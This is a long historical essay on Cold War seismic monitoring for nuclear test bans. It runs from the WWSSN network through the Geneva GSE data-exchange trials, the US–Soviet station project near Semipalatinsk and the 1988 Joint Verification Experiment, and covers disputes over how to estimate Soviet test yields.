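Calibration was the most original feature. An operator could set the magnification of the fast instruments from 3,125 to 400,000, in steps that doubled it, with almost no change in how the instrument treated different frequencies. The equipment put a known pulse at the beginning and end of every record. A seismologist could use the shape of that pulse to work out how the instrument had been responding, convert the trace into ground movement, and compare a recording from Iceland with one from Australia. Few earlier networks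 had managed this, according to *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, a National Academies report from the mid-1970s. Without calibration, averaging magnitudes over many stations would have mixed differences between instruments with differences in the ground.

The network was slow, however. Stations recorded on photographic paper, developed it on site and sent it away for copying, so nobody could have used the network to spot a test on the day it happened. Anyone who wanted to analyse the records by computer had to convert them to numbers by hand, which took a long time and introduced errors.

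### What hosts gained and what the United States gained

The Coast and Geodetic Survey looked mainly for institutions that had shown a lasting interest in seismology or seemed likely to develop a research programme. It chose a few other sites for their location or low background noise. Hosts received the instruments as a gift, and American technicians came every year to repair and calibrate them.

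The host also gained access to the other stations' records. The stations sent their seismograms to a centre in Washington, which photographed them and supplied copies to anyone at a nominal price. A university with a single set of instruments could therefore study earthquakes with data from the whole network, which was probably more valuable to many small departments than the instruments themselves.

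Hosts paid for part of the stations themselves. According to the National Academies, by 1967 American institutions other than ARPA had contributed more than $2.7 million to equipment, installation and upkeep, and foreign scientific organisations had contributed perhaps more than $6.5 million. The foreign share was roughly a third of the total. This is good evidence that hosts valued the research, since an institution that only wanted to please Washington could have accepted the gift and spent as little as possible.

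In return, the United States gained coverage of places where it would have struggled to build its own stations. It could not place stations in the countries that interested it most, but these were not strictly necessary because seismic waves cross borders.

The Soviet bloc stayed out of the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, although the organisers had invited its institutions to join. A newsletter that promoted the network around the world carried a map of the stations in every issue. The Soviet Union was blank on it, which made staying out look like a refusal to help science. China, France and French-speaking African countries also stayed out. China and France were building nuclear weapons, and reportedly stayed out to keep the option of testing them. Canada had its own standardised network, and researchers often combined its data with the American records.

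### Earthquake science and the network's survival

The stations quickly led to large advances in earthquake research. During the 1960s the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located rose by a factor of three to five, and so did the precision of the locations. On a map, the earthquakes formed narrow, almost continuous belts around large quiet areas. These belts are the edges of the plates that make up the Earth's outer shell, and the pattern became important evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the plates move.

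The network's recordings also showed how the plates move. With reliable readings of the first ground movement at stations all around an earthquake, a seismologist can work out how the fault is oriented and which way it slipped. Inconsistencies in these results fell from about 20% to less than 1% once the network's data became available. This improvement let seismologists test and confirm a prediction of plate tectonics, that rock along certain fractures in the ocean floor slips in the opposite direction to the one geologists had assumed.

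The Geneva experts had also hoped to use first movements to identify secret tests, so better readings helped both groups. The archive also shows this overlap. Technicians have since scanned many of the old films, and Legacy Seismic Data's *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network* estimates that the scans contain 153 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more and 156 nuclear events.

The National Academy of Sciences attributes part of seismology's growth in these years to the general expansion of research after the war and to the search for oil. But a global study of how faults slip needed comparable stations on every side of an earthquake, and there were too few before the WWSSN.

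Pentagon funding ended in 1967, just as the network reached its full size, and no other agency replaced all of it. The National Science Foundation paid $283,500 a year through 1972 to keep the foreign stations and the copying service going, and local institutions took on some of the American stations. The US Geological Survey later became responsible for the network, but the Department of the Interior cut the network's funding from one year's budget request and the White House budget office cut it from the next. By the mid-1970s, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit, and the quality of the records was starting to decline. A National Academies panel asked for at least $860,000 a year to fix this.

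The network nevertheless ran until 1996, almost thirty years after the Pentagon stopped paying for it. Earthquake research had given it users who would argue for it and an agency with a reason to adopt it, which a purely military network would have lacked, but it had not given it a secure budget. If governments lose interest in arms control, other monitoring systems that rely on a civilian purpose will probably also stay open but slowly deteriorate. Instruments that drift out of calibration are a particular problem for verification, because a government that dislikes a reading can blame the instrument.

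### What hosts could have known

According to Danish historical research on this "seismograph diplomacy", the United States presented the network to participating countries as an advance in basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. If so, that omission helped recruit hosts for the most successful scientific network of its time.

The general purpose was public, though. The Geneva experts' report, which proposed new instruments for existing stations to help police a test ban, became a United Nations document in August 1958. The *New York Times* printed the text of the Berkner panel's report on seismological research on 13 June 1959. In 1960 the journal *Science* published a notice that the United States was offering aid to stations that joined a global network with standardised equipment. Romney was one of its two authors, so any well-informed seismologist would have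 known that the Air Force was interested.

Vela's managers were just as open with technical readers. The Advanced Research Projects Agency's *Project VELA Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* covers the layout and operation of the standard network alongside other research on detecting nuclear explosions. *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, published a little over two years into the negotiations, explains that American policy was to sign a test ban only with an effective control system, and presents the programme as a way to develop that system. In *Detection and Identification of Nuclear Explosions Underground (Project VELA UNIFORM)*, Bates (1962), who worked in the Pentagon's Nuclear Test Detection Office, called the programme the first full national effort to develop a particular arms-control technology.

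A foreign ministry could have learned from published sources why the United States was giving away seismographs. That does not refute the Danish claim, because publishing the reason in Washington is different from telling a host. The director of a small observatory may never have seen an American engineering journal, and material for the wider public was one-sided. In its 1971 summary, the Geological Survey called the network a truly international programme for earthquake studies and did not mention nuclear tests. The panel's suggestion that the United States act alone was in a confidential document. Historians of Cold War earth science also describe cases in which friendly relations with a foreign government helped the United States monitor nuclear tests covertly, though they add that funding for earthquake research was explicitly tied to test detection.

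American officials most likely spoke freely about the network's purpose at home and played it down abroad. The letters that offered instruments to each host would be better evidence than newspapers and journals. So would records of what the Air Force did with the seismograms, since the word "full" in the Danish claim allows for the possibility that hosts knew the network could detect explosions but not who was using it for that. By the mid-1970s, the National Academies listed the detection of nuclear explosions among the network's achievements, alongside plate tectonics. Today, *Vela*, an entry in DARPA's official timeline, gives detection as the reason for building the network.

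Whatever the hosts were told, the United States seems to have gained little by playing down the network's purpose. If China and France stayed out to protect their own testing, they already understood what the instruments could do. Most of the countries that joined had no tests to hide. Playing down the purpose could have made a difference with some non-aligned governments, which might have refused a station openly meant to detect Soviet explosions. But the network still had about 115 stations in the early 1970s, a decade after the purpose had appeared in print, which suggests that few hosts objected strongly enough to close one.

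They had little reason to mind, because a seismometer reveals almost nothing about the institution that houses it. A host might object, however, if it discovered that a more intrusive instrument had a second purpose. Equipment inside a data centre could expose information about a company's customers or research. A government that learned of the second purpose only later would also have good reason to doubt the next offer of scientific cooperation.

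The United States dealt with the problem in the WWSSN's successor, the Global Seismographic Network, by announcing both purposes. The US Geological Survey and a consortium of universities were building the network in the 1990s, with 128 stations planned in more than 80 countries. When the United States signed the test ban treaty in September 1996, the National Science Foundation told the press in *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996) that stations from this research network would help verify it. The end of the Cold War made the announcement easier.

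### Shared records, American control

A country can share a monitoring network's data while keeping control of the network, as the United States did with the WWSSN. Any scientist could buy copies of the records and check an American conclusion against them, but the United States designed the stations, chose the sites, owned the copying centre and paid most of the costs. When the US government cut the maintenance budget, stations in some 60 countries went without visits, and their hosts had no vote on the cut.

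The WWSSN is strong evidence that civilian systems build the ability to measure. Decades before the treaty, it gave seismologists the calibrated earthquake records they needed to recognise an explosion. It is much weaker evidence that shared systems build trust between rivals, because the rivals did not share it. The Soviet Union ran its own standardised network of 168 stations, with a different type of seismograph. Each side could compare recordings within its own network, but neither had helped choose the other's instruments or had a routine way to check the other's readings.

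## Twenty years of joint seismic trials before the treaty

From 1976 to 1996, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to design a monitoring network that all their governments could use. Their committee, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), reported to the multilateral disarmament talks there, now called the Conference on Disarmament. It also ran three large trials in which dozens of countries pooled earthquake readings. The trials gave rival scientists a routine way to examine each other's data, which they had lacked in the 1960s.

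### A technical mandate

Seismologists had met occasionally at the Geneva talks since 1958. After one meeting in July 1973, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a lecture by an Italian former member of the group. Sweden presented draft terms of reference for such a group on 22 April 1976. The countries already doing research on seismic verification supported the proposal, according to *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Basham, 1976).

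The conference created the group on 22 July 1976. It asked the experts to specify a global network of existing and planned seismic stations, along with the links and centres that would carry and process their data. Experts from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. Eight of the countries belonged to the Soviet bloc, and others, such as Sweden, Finland and India, were neutral or non-aligned. The Soviet Union and Britain missed the first session. China and France, which had also stayed out of the American network, attended none of the four, though China was taking part by 1986.

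The group's remit covered only technical cooperation, so the experts held no formal discussion of how governments would use the data to judge a suspected violation. Peter Basham, a Canadian seismologist, described these limits in a confidential account for colleagues, *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977).

Politics still shaped the technical work because every report needed unanimous agreement. The 1977 draft had an appendix on estimating the yield of explosions. Its Swedish author removed all the figures and tables, along with a section on differences between the American and Soviet test sites. Sweden had decided not to press controversial points while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a test ban. The Soviet delegates asked for a calculation of what an ideal network could detect. Basham assumed they wanted an optimistic result to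 support their view that a test ban did not need on-site inspections.

Basham expected the group's first report to contain nothing striking for seismologists. He was tempted to say that the most important result so far was that two dozen seismologists from East, West and non-aligned countries had visibly agreed on something. Basham wrote this at the time and had no need to flatter the group, so it is useful evidence. It suggests that the early sessions improved working relations more than measurement.

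### Measurements first, recordings later

The GSE sorted seismic data into two levels. Level I data were measurements from a recording, such as a signal's arrival time, amplitude and frequency, which each station would report routinely, typically for ten or more events a day. Level II data were mainly waveforms, the recordings themselves, which a station would send on request when an event looked interesting.

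Level I came first partly because it was easy to send. The group planned to use the World Meteorological Organization's Global Telecommunication System, which national weather services on both sides of the Cold War already used to exchange observations. Telex links of the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second, according to Console. A seismometer that takes 20 readings a second, at 16 bits each, produces 320 bits a second on a single channel, so the link could carry a short list of measurements but could not keep up with even one continuous recording.

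States probably also preferred Level I because it let their own analysts decide which signals to report and how large they were, and other countries had to trust the results. With a waveform, a foreign analyst can redo the measurement or find a signal that the host left out. In the 1991 trial, data centres found several hundred additional signals in recordings they had requested. The omissions may not have been deliberate, but a government with a test to hide would have had good reason to withhold its waveforms.

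The group's three large trials, GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3 (short for GSE Technical Test), moved from measurements to recordings on request and then to continuous recordings.

| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 2 June 1991 | January 1995 to February 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | over 50 |
| Seismic stations | 75 | 60 | over 50 sending data continuously, plus others on request |
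| Data | Level I | Levels I and II | continuous waveforms from the main stations |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Arlington, Virginia |

### GSETT-1 and the weather service's links

The first large trial took eight years to arrange. In 1977 Norway wanted to start planning one immediately and to have results before the end of 1978. The Soviet Union proposed an experiment with 45 to 50 stations and data centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne, but only after a test ban had entered into force. American and Japanese experts asked the Soviet delegates in private whether they would take part sooner but got no clear answer, and the group postponed the question.

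There was still no treaty in 1984, but the Soviet Union joined GSETT-1 and ran one of its data centres. The test's modest official purpose may have made this easier. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) lists six aims, which all concern measuring, sending, receiving or storing data, not telling an explosion from an earthquake. Smaller exchanges in 1980 and 1981 had also shown that the weather links could carry Level I data, and the World Meteorological Organization had authorised their regular use for this from December 1983.

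Each station's signals went through a national facility, which put the measurements into a standard message and sent it over the weather links. Some stations were connected to their national facility by computer, while others mailed their recordings. The three data centres combined the messages into lists of events, sent the lists to the participants and asked them to resend any garbled or missing messages.

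In many parts of the world the links delivered data quickly and without distortion, and most of the procedures worked, according to a progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1986). The main weakness was coverage. Stations were only where participating countries offered them, so parts of the weather network went untested and the data centres handled fewer events than they would in a finished system. Because participants exchanged no waveforms, the centres also could not check measurements against the original recordings.

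### The Soviet offer of 1986

In March 1986 the group agreed that the trial had been a success but not on what to do next. Some delegations argued that its work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty. Others replied that such matters were outside a technical group's responsibilities. The progress report does not name either side, but its wording for the treaty, a "complete and general prohibition of nuclear weapon tests", also appears in the Soviet paper of 1977, so the first side probably included the Soviet Union. That side's argument had some merit, because no test-ban negotiations were under way and governments could have used endless trials as a substitute.

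The deadlock ended that summer. On 9 July the Soviet party leadership backed joint research with American scientists on verifying that no tests were taking place, in a resolution titled *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (CPSU Central Committee, 1986). Later that month, the GSE agreed to hold a large experiment with Level II data. A British minister told the House of Lords in October that a Soviet proposal for sending such data promptly had "removed an important block" to this agreement (Hansard, 1986). On 15 August the Soviet Union followed up with a two-page paper, *Seismic verification of the non-conducting of nuclear tests* (USSR, 1986).

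This sequence suggests that the decision came from political leaders in Moscow. Neither the party resolution nor the British statement cites the results of GSETT-1 as a reason. Still, the group was ready to act on the decision. Its 1984 report to the Conference on Disarmament had already specified Level II data and ways to exchange them, and a study group led by a Norwegian and a Bulgarian was working on formats. According to a later Conference progress report, by 1988 the experts had drafted a new system based on the rapid exchange of both waveforms and measurements.

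### GSETT-2 and the problem of four data centres

GSETT-2 was much more demanding. National data centres picked out signals and sent them on with short waveform segments, work that involved more than 100 people in the participating countries. In a preliminary evaluation, the Conference on Disarmament (1991) counted about 65,000 signals and more than 80,000 waveform segments. Seven of the 34 countries sent no waveforms.

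The communications mostly worked, although the satellite link between Moscow and Washington was not installed until a week after the trial began. Fewer than 2% of messages had formatting errors, but about 20% of the signals arrived after the deadline. The data centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. The final bulletins, due after seven days, were generally a day or two late and occasionally more than two weeks late. The centres left more than half of the signals unmatched to any event, partly because national centres were now reporting many signals from small local events.

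A more serious problem was that the four data centres disagreed. Although they compared their event lists every day, only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared on all four lists. 60% appeared on at least three, so two-fifths came from only one or two centres. In a dispute over a suspected test, each government could have chosen the list that suited it. The published figures do not show whether Moscow and Washington differed more than other pairs, so the disagreement may not have been political. Late data, software faults and too few staff are all plausible causes.

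The group had several centres because of a political compromise. In 1977 the Soviet Union insisted on having one on its own territory, citing the weather network, which had main hubs in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. Several delegations replied that a single centre was technically enough, and the Dutch delegate called any others a political requirement that did not concern the group. The experts eventually proposed more than one, to achieve "a reliability acceptable to all". During GSETT-2, reconciling the four sets of results proved so complex that the group came to prefer a single centre, according to North and Stead in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*.

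Coverage was still poor. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, and there were few in Africa and South America. Results were excellent where good stations were close together. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, put the detection threshold in western and northern Norway near magnitude 2.5. Elsewhere, even some larger earthquakes appeared well away from the plate boundaries where they should have been, a sign that the centres had located them badly.

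The group had also not yet studied identification, though it had existed for 15 years and had the word in its official title. In its 1991 evaluation, the group called identification crucial for governments and said that GSETT-2 had produced the first common data set for studying it. IRIS, an American consortium for earthquake research, has since released data on 3,000 of the trial's events.

### GSETT-3 and the prototype data centre

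The end of the Cold War removed long-standing objections to sending continuous waveforms as they were recorded. For GSETT-3, the group replaced the four data centres with a single prototype in Arlington, near Washington. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had paid for the standardised seismographs of the 1960s, ran it. Accepting this arrangement was a large concession for countries that had once insisted on several centres. But participants could obtain the data and results themselves, and visitors from more than 30 countries helped to develop, run or evaluate the centre.

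Work began in May 1993, with two analysts reviewing data from northern Europe two days a week. From 1 January 1995 a team of 9 to 12 analysts covered the whole world every day and published a reviewed bulletin within 48 hours. Ringdal (1996) wrote that the system had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. By February 2000 its bulletins contained 99,212 events, or about 53 a day.

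Running the system for five years exposed faults that a six-week trial would probably have missed. In October 1994, during the build-up, a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Kuril Islands produced more signals at once than the software for grouping them into events could handle. The centre replaced the software in March 1996. A database failure in May 1995 left a week without bulletins. A similar failure in 1997 lasted four days, but the centre still produced a bulletin for every day.

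Analysts' time was another constraint. Analysts rejected about half of the events on the automatic lists and added roughly a tenth of those in the final bulletin. In June 1996 the centre began processing seven days of data in a five-day working week, and bulletins then took two to five days.

The centre also re-examined whether different analysts would reach the same results. In May 1996 two teams analysed data independently, and their bulletins differed mainly in events close to the detection threshold. This is more reassuring than the result of GSETT-2, because large events would matter most in a dispute. But both teams belonged to the same project, so this was a weaker test of whether rivals would agree, and governments were most likely to argue about small events.

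The seismic network was far ahead of the others the treaty would need. The prototype centre began processing underwater sound in 1996, using data from only two underwater microphone stations and one land station that recorded sound waves arriving from the sea. It had few recordings of underwater explosions for tuning its software. Monitoring of low-pitched sound in the air developed even more slowly, and the first array built to the treaty's design opened only in December 1999. The seismologists' long head start shows how much time a new kind of monitoring may need.

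Earthquake science also benefited. The US Geological Survey began using the prototype centre's readings in 1995, and the number of events with a magnitude in its catalogue rose sharply that year. The International Seismological Centre, which compiles a worldwide earthquake catalogue, began finding fewer events that everyone else had missed, especially in the southern oceans.

### What passed to the CTBTO

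Treaty negotiations opened in 1994 with a mandate, as published by the Acronym Institute, to take the GSE's work into account. In 1996 the GSE reported to the Conference on Disarmament that GSETT-3 had confirmed the value of a single data centre, about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones. The treaty's seismic network fits that design.

The working procedures also carried over. In 2017, the CTBTO issued its bulletins on North Korea's test on much the same timetable that the National Research Council had described for the trial in 1995. The standard message format kept its content but changed its name from GSE 2.1 to IMS 1.0.

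The International Data Centre in Vienna took over the daily bulletins on 20 February 2000, before it had received all the software from Arlington. The software arrived in a series of releases that ended early in 2002. Some of that software had come from Norway and Australia. Arlington kept three analysts and continued to test improvements.

Console recalls that analysts and engineers trained at the prototype centre went on to support the system in Vienna, and that many GSE members joined the CTBTO's staff or its working group on verification. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was the GSE's scientific secretary for all twenty years and then led tasks in the working group until 2016. His colleague Svein Mykkeltveit, who had helped plan GSETT-3, held similar roles until 2019. They knew why earlier designs had failed, which is hard to learn from a manual.

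The treaty's seismic system used the trial network's software and many of the same people, which is strong evidence that joint trials can build the ability to measure. The system also had the same gap as the trials, because the treaty, like the GSE, left the identification of explosions largely to individual governments.

### Why the group lasted

Several people who led the GSE, including its second chairman and its scientific secretary, attribute its success mainly to committed scientists and national institutes, which contributed large resources. They also cite long mandates, the freedom to choose leaders and manage the work, and an official status that kept the group in touch with diplomats. They are judging their own work, and Ringdal and colleagues acknowledge in their history of NORSAR that their experiences colour their account.

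Records from the time support much of this account. The group's August 1979 mandate was still in force in 1991, so the experts did not need a new one each time political interest faded. Five study groups prepared GSETT-1, and three of them had one leader from a Western country and one from the Soviet bloc. NORSAR showed what a strong institute could contribute when it hosted a workshop for the whole disarmament conference in 1985, with 84 participants from 41 countries.

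However, relying on national institutes made participation uneven. In 1991 some countries sent only limited data because they lacked money or reliable stations, and others needed a foreign institute to run all or part of their data centre. A network that depends on what its members can afford will tend to have gaps where scientific institutions are poor. The group also had limited freedom to manage itself, since the need for consensus allowed governments to delay a trial in 1977 and block agreement on the next one in early 1986.

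The leaders' explanation accounts better for the group's survival than for its progress. The GSE had long mandates, its own management and strong institutes before and after 1986. But it could plan a large waveform exchange only after Soviet policy changed, and continuous data came only after the Cold War. American money also helped, since North and Stead attribute the prototype centre's rapid development partly to significant extra funding.

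VERTIC, a verification organisation in London, has proposed an expert group on nuclear disarmament modelled on the GSE. It planned consultations in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America to test support, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). Such a group could work out formats, train people and find faults years before a treaty, as the GSE did. Its members would still have to wait for their governments to release the most revealing data.

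## Rival scientists at each other's nuclear sites

In the Geneva trials, every country ran its own stations on its own territory. But in 1986 American seismologists set up instruments around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan. Two years later the American and Soviet governments each let the other measure a nuclear explosion from a few metres away.

These experiments arose from a dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they were complying until then. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

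### Why Soviet tests looked too large

According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American formula for converting magnitude to yield came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle, the layer below the Earth's crust, is hot under both sites, and hot rock absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk absorbs less, so a Soviet explosion there looked bigger from a distance than a Nevada explosion of the same yield.

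American seismologists had seen the same effect on their own territory. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, where the rock also carries seismic waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The US government classified its coefficients, but a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 will serve as an illustration for Nevada. The hard-rock formula for Semipalatinsk gives a 150-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get:

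log10(Y) = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67

That is a yield of about 460 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be three times the limit. The same two formulas turn LONGSHOT's 80 kilotons into about 260, fairly close to the real misreading of 300, which suggests the illustration is realistic.

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested because they did not want to underestimate a Soviet test. In the illustration, the full correction is 0.40 magnitude units. With a correction of 0.20, a 150-kiloton test would still look like one of about 260 kilotons, so the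 smaller correction reduced the risk of missing a violation but made a false accusation much more likely.

Yield estimates also had a random error, which officials described as a "factor of two". If the Soviet Union exploded 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. Thomas Cochran, a physicist who opposed the administration on testing, explained the uncertainty in much the same way in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990). The bigger mistake was to treat the whole range as room for cheating. A government that secretly tested at 300 kilotons could not control the error, and its test would have only about a 1-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or less and the same chance of measuring more than 600.

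Analysts can reduce random error by combining independent measurements. If each method has an uncertainty factor K and there are Z methods, the combined factor is:

F = K^(1/√Z)

With K = 2, combining two methods gives an uncertainty factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. One promising method used Lg waves, which travel through the continental crust but die out under oceans, so it worked best with stations in or near the Soviet Union. But combining methods could not remove the systematic error due to the rock. To correct that error, analysts needed Soviet explosions whose yields they knew.

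To address this problem, the 1974 treaty required each country, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area. Several senators opposed ratification, however, because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. The data could have eased their doubts, but the two countries did not exchange it until June 1988.

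Soviet secrecy made the argument harder to settle. According to *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a history of the joint experiments, censors cut articles about the alleged violations, even those arguing that there had been none, out of Western journals before the journals reached libraries.

### The private agreement of 1986

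Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked Ronald Reagan to stop American ones. Reagan declined, citing doubts about verification. On 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation. It provided for three seismic stations around each country's main test site, where scientists from both sides would work together.

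NRDC was an unlikely partner because it did no seismology of its own. It recruited seismologists from universities in California, Nevada and Colorado, and charitable foundations provided most of the money. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million. The report said the project's political purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

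The Soviet organiser was Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the academy. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he recalled discussing the idea with Gorbachev and the chief of the general staff before the agreement. The military strongly opposed it, according to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010). The Americans began setting up the first station on 9 July 1986, the day the party leadership approved the project. According to Velikhov in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, they started a week before final permission arrived. The CPSU Central Committee ordered its propaganda department to publicise the work with an interview in *Pravda* and television pictures from a station.

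The Americans received geological data and could choose where to put their stations, but they could not enter the test site, and the stations were 200–300 km from it. To satisfy the military, the agreement also required the scientists to switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed. It resumed in February 1987, so the stations could not monitor the tests that had caused the quarrel.

They could still record earthquakes, quarry blasts and test detonations of chemical explosives. The team began with portable equipment and then prepared boreholes 70–100 metres deep in granite, away from much of the surface noise (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, 1987). The permanent instruments would take 250 readings a second to capture the high frequencies that might reveal small explosions.

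In September 1987 the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons in Kazakhstan, and the stations recorded them clearly. Waves from one 10-ton blast reached a station 255 km away at the same time as waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand. Even so, the blast stands out in the recording, which appears in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. Velikhov reported that instruments could reliably detect a 10-ton explosion at 650 km in the Soviet Union but only at 300 km in the United States.

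The measurements were also relevant to the dispute about yields. Amramina and Pilipenko report that the rock near Semipalatinsk absorbed much less energy than the rock in Nevada, so waves from an explosion there should be more than twice as large as those from an equal explosion in Nevada at the same distance. That difference alone could inflate a yield estimate by a factor of about 2.5. But the Office of Technology Assessment cautioned that seismologists disagreed about how far results from a few stations near one test site applied to the rest of the Soviet Union.

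### Washington's response

During test-ban talks in 1979, the American government proposed putting its own seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet side accepted a few months later, but by then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and new American controls on technology exports prevented delivery of the seismograph.

In 1986 the Reagan administration was much less keen. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, publicly criticised the NRDC project, although NRDC said others in the government were quietly helping. Soviet seismologists came to the United States that November to choose sites around the Nevada test site. The administration would let them visit the area only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method of measuring yield. The Soviet side replied that the seismologists were the wrong delegation for those events. The seismologists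 had to choose their sites using materials supplied by their American colleagues, and the stations did not start work until early 1988.

The delay gave Soviet engineers time to improve their equipment. The Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow had concluded in 1986 that American instruments performed about as well as the best Soviet ones but were much closer to ready for use. The institute worked with a design bureau in Georgia on a digital recording system, which Soviet specialists later installed beside American equipment at Deep Springs, California. Because both sets of instruments recorded at the same site, each side could check the other's readings directly.

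The private project soon became a public one. A new agreement in June 1987 moved the Soviet stations away from the test site and added two more. In April 1988 the US Geological Survey and the IRIS consortium joined the Moscow institute in a programme to continue the work. The Pentagon's research agency later funded the American part. Four of the relocated stations were running by September 1988, in time for an official experiment at Semipalatinsk.

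### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted to renegotiate the 1974 treaty around CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave from an underground explosion. Before the test, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into the second hole. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments measure the cable's length over a few thousandths of a second, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

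The administration called this a direct measurement and put its uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But CORRTEX, like a seismometer, measures ground motion, from which analysts have to infer the yield. Near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which readings analysts use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, readings over 4.5 milliseconds gave yields from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110. A narrower selection gave an average of 60, but analysts needed experience with similar rock and explosions to know which readings to select.

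CORRTEX is also more intrusive than seismic monitoring, as Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, pointed out. The host has to admit foreign technicians before the test and give them details of the rock and the position of the bomb. The method can't detect secret tests, because it requires the host to let the other side drill a hole beside the bomb. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear arms control policy, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this limitation as an advantage. The more time the two sides spent on methods that had no use under a complete ban, he explained, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for such a ban.

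Moscow may have had its own reasons to go along. A Soviet foreign ministry official said that the government did not want to offend Washington while it was seeking larger cuts in nuclear and conventional forces. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapons scientists also welcomed a distraction from pressure for a complete ban.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded one nuclear device at its own test site while specialists from the other side helped measure the explosion. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measurements there gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Measurements from Soviet seismic stations thousands of kilometres away gave 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The State Department said the test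 complied with the treaty.

That was a reasonable conclusion, because 140 kilotons is well within CORRTEX's margin of error. But for years the American government had treated readings above 150 kilotons as likely Soviet violations, even when random error could explain them. TASS reported that American instruments had registered an American "violation".

The Soviet explosion took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined the explosion's surface-wave and body-wave magnitudes and estimated the yield at 113 kilotons, using formulas that seismologists had worked out before the experiment. Independent scientists could therefore estimate the yield of a Soviet test without a cable in the ground.

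The two governments also exchanged yields from earlier tests, and the Soviet Union supplied five. The United States kept these yields and the results of the joint experiment secret, although Moscow did not object to publishing them. In 1989 a Soviet journal published details of 96 old tests at Semipalatinsk, including 22 exact yields. Seismologists had usable Lg readings from Norway for four of the tests with known yields, and all four of their estimates were within 30% of the published figures. Four tests is a small sample, but the error was no larger than the one the administration claimed for CORRTEX.

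An Office of Technology Assessment study had already concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but gave Congress no technical evidence when it asked. Van der Vink had directed the study, and he and Paine rely on it in their attack on the administration, so the two works are not independent. The study did have a broad advisory panel, including a former CIA director and specialists from the weapons laboratories, though the panel did not necessarily endorse its conclusions.

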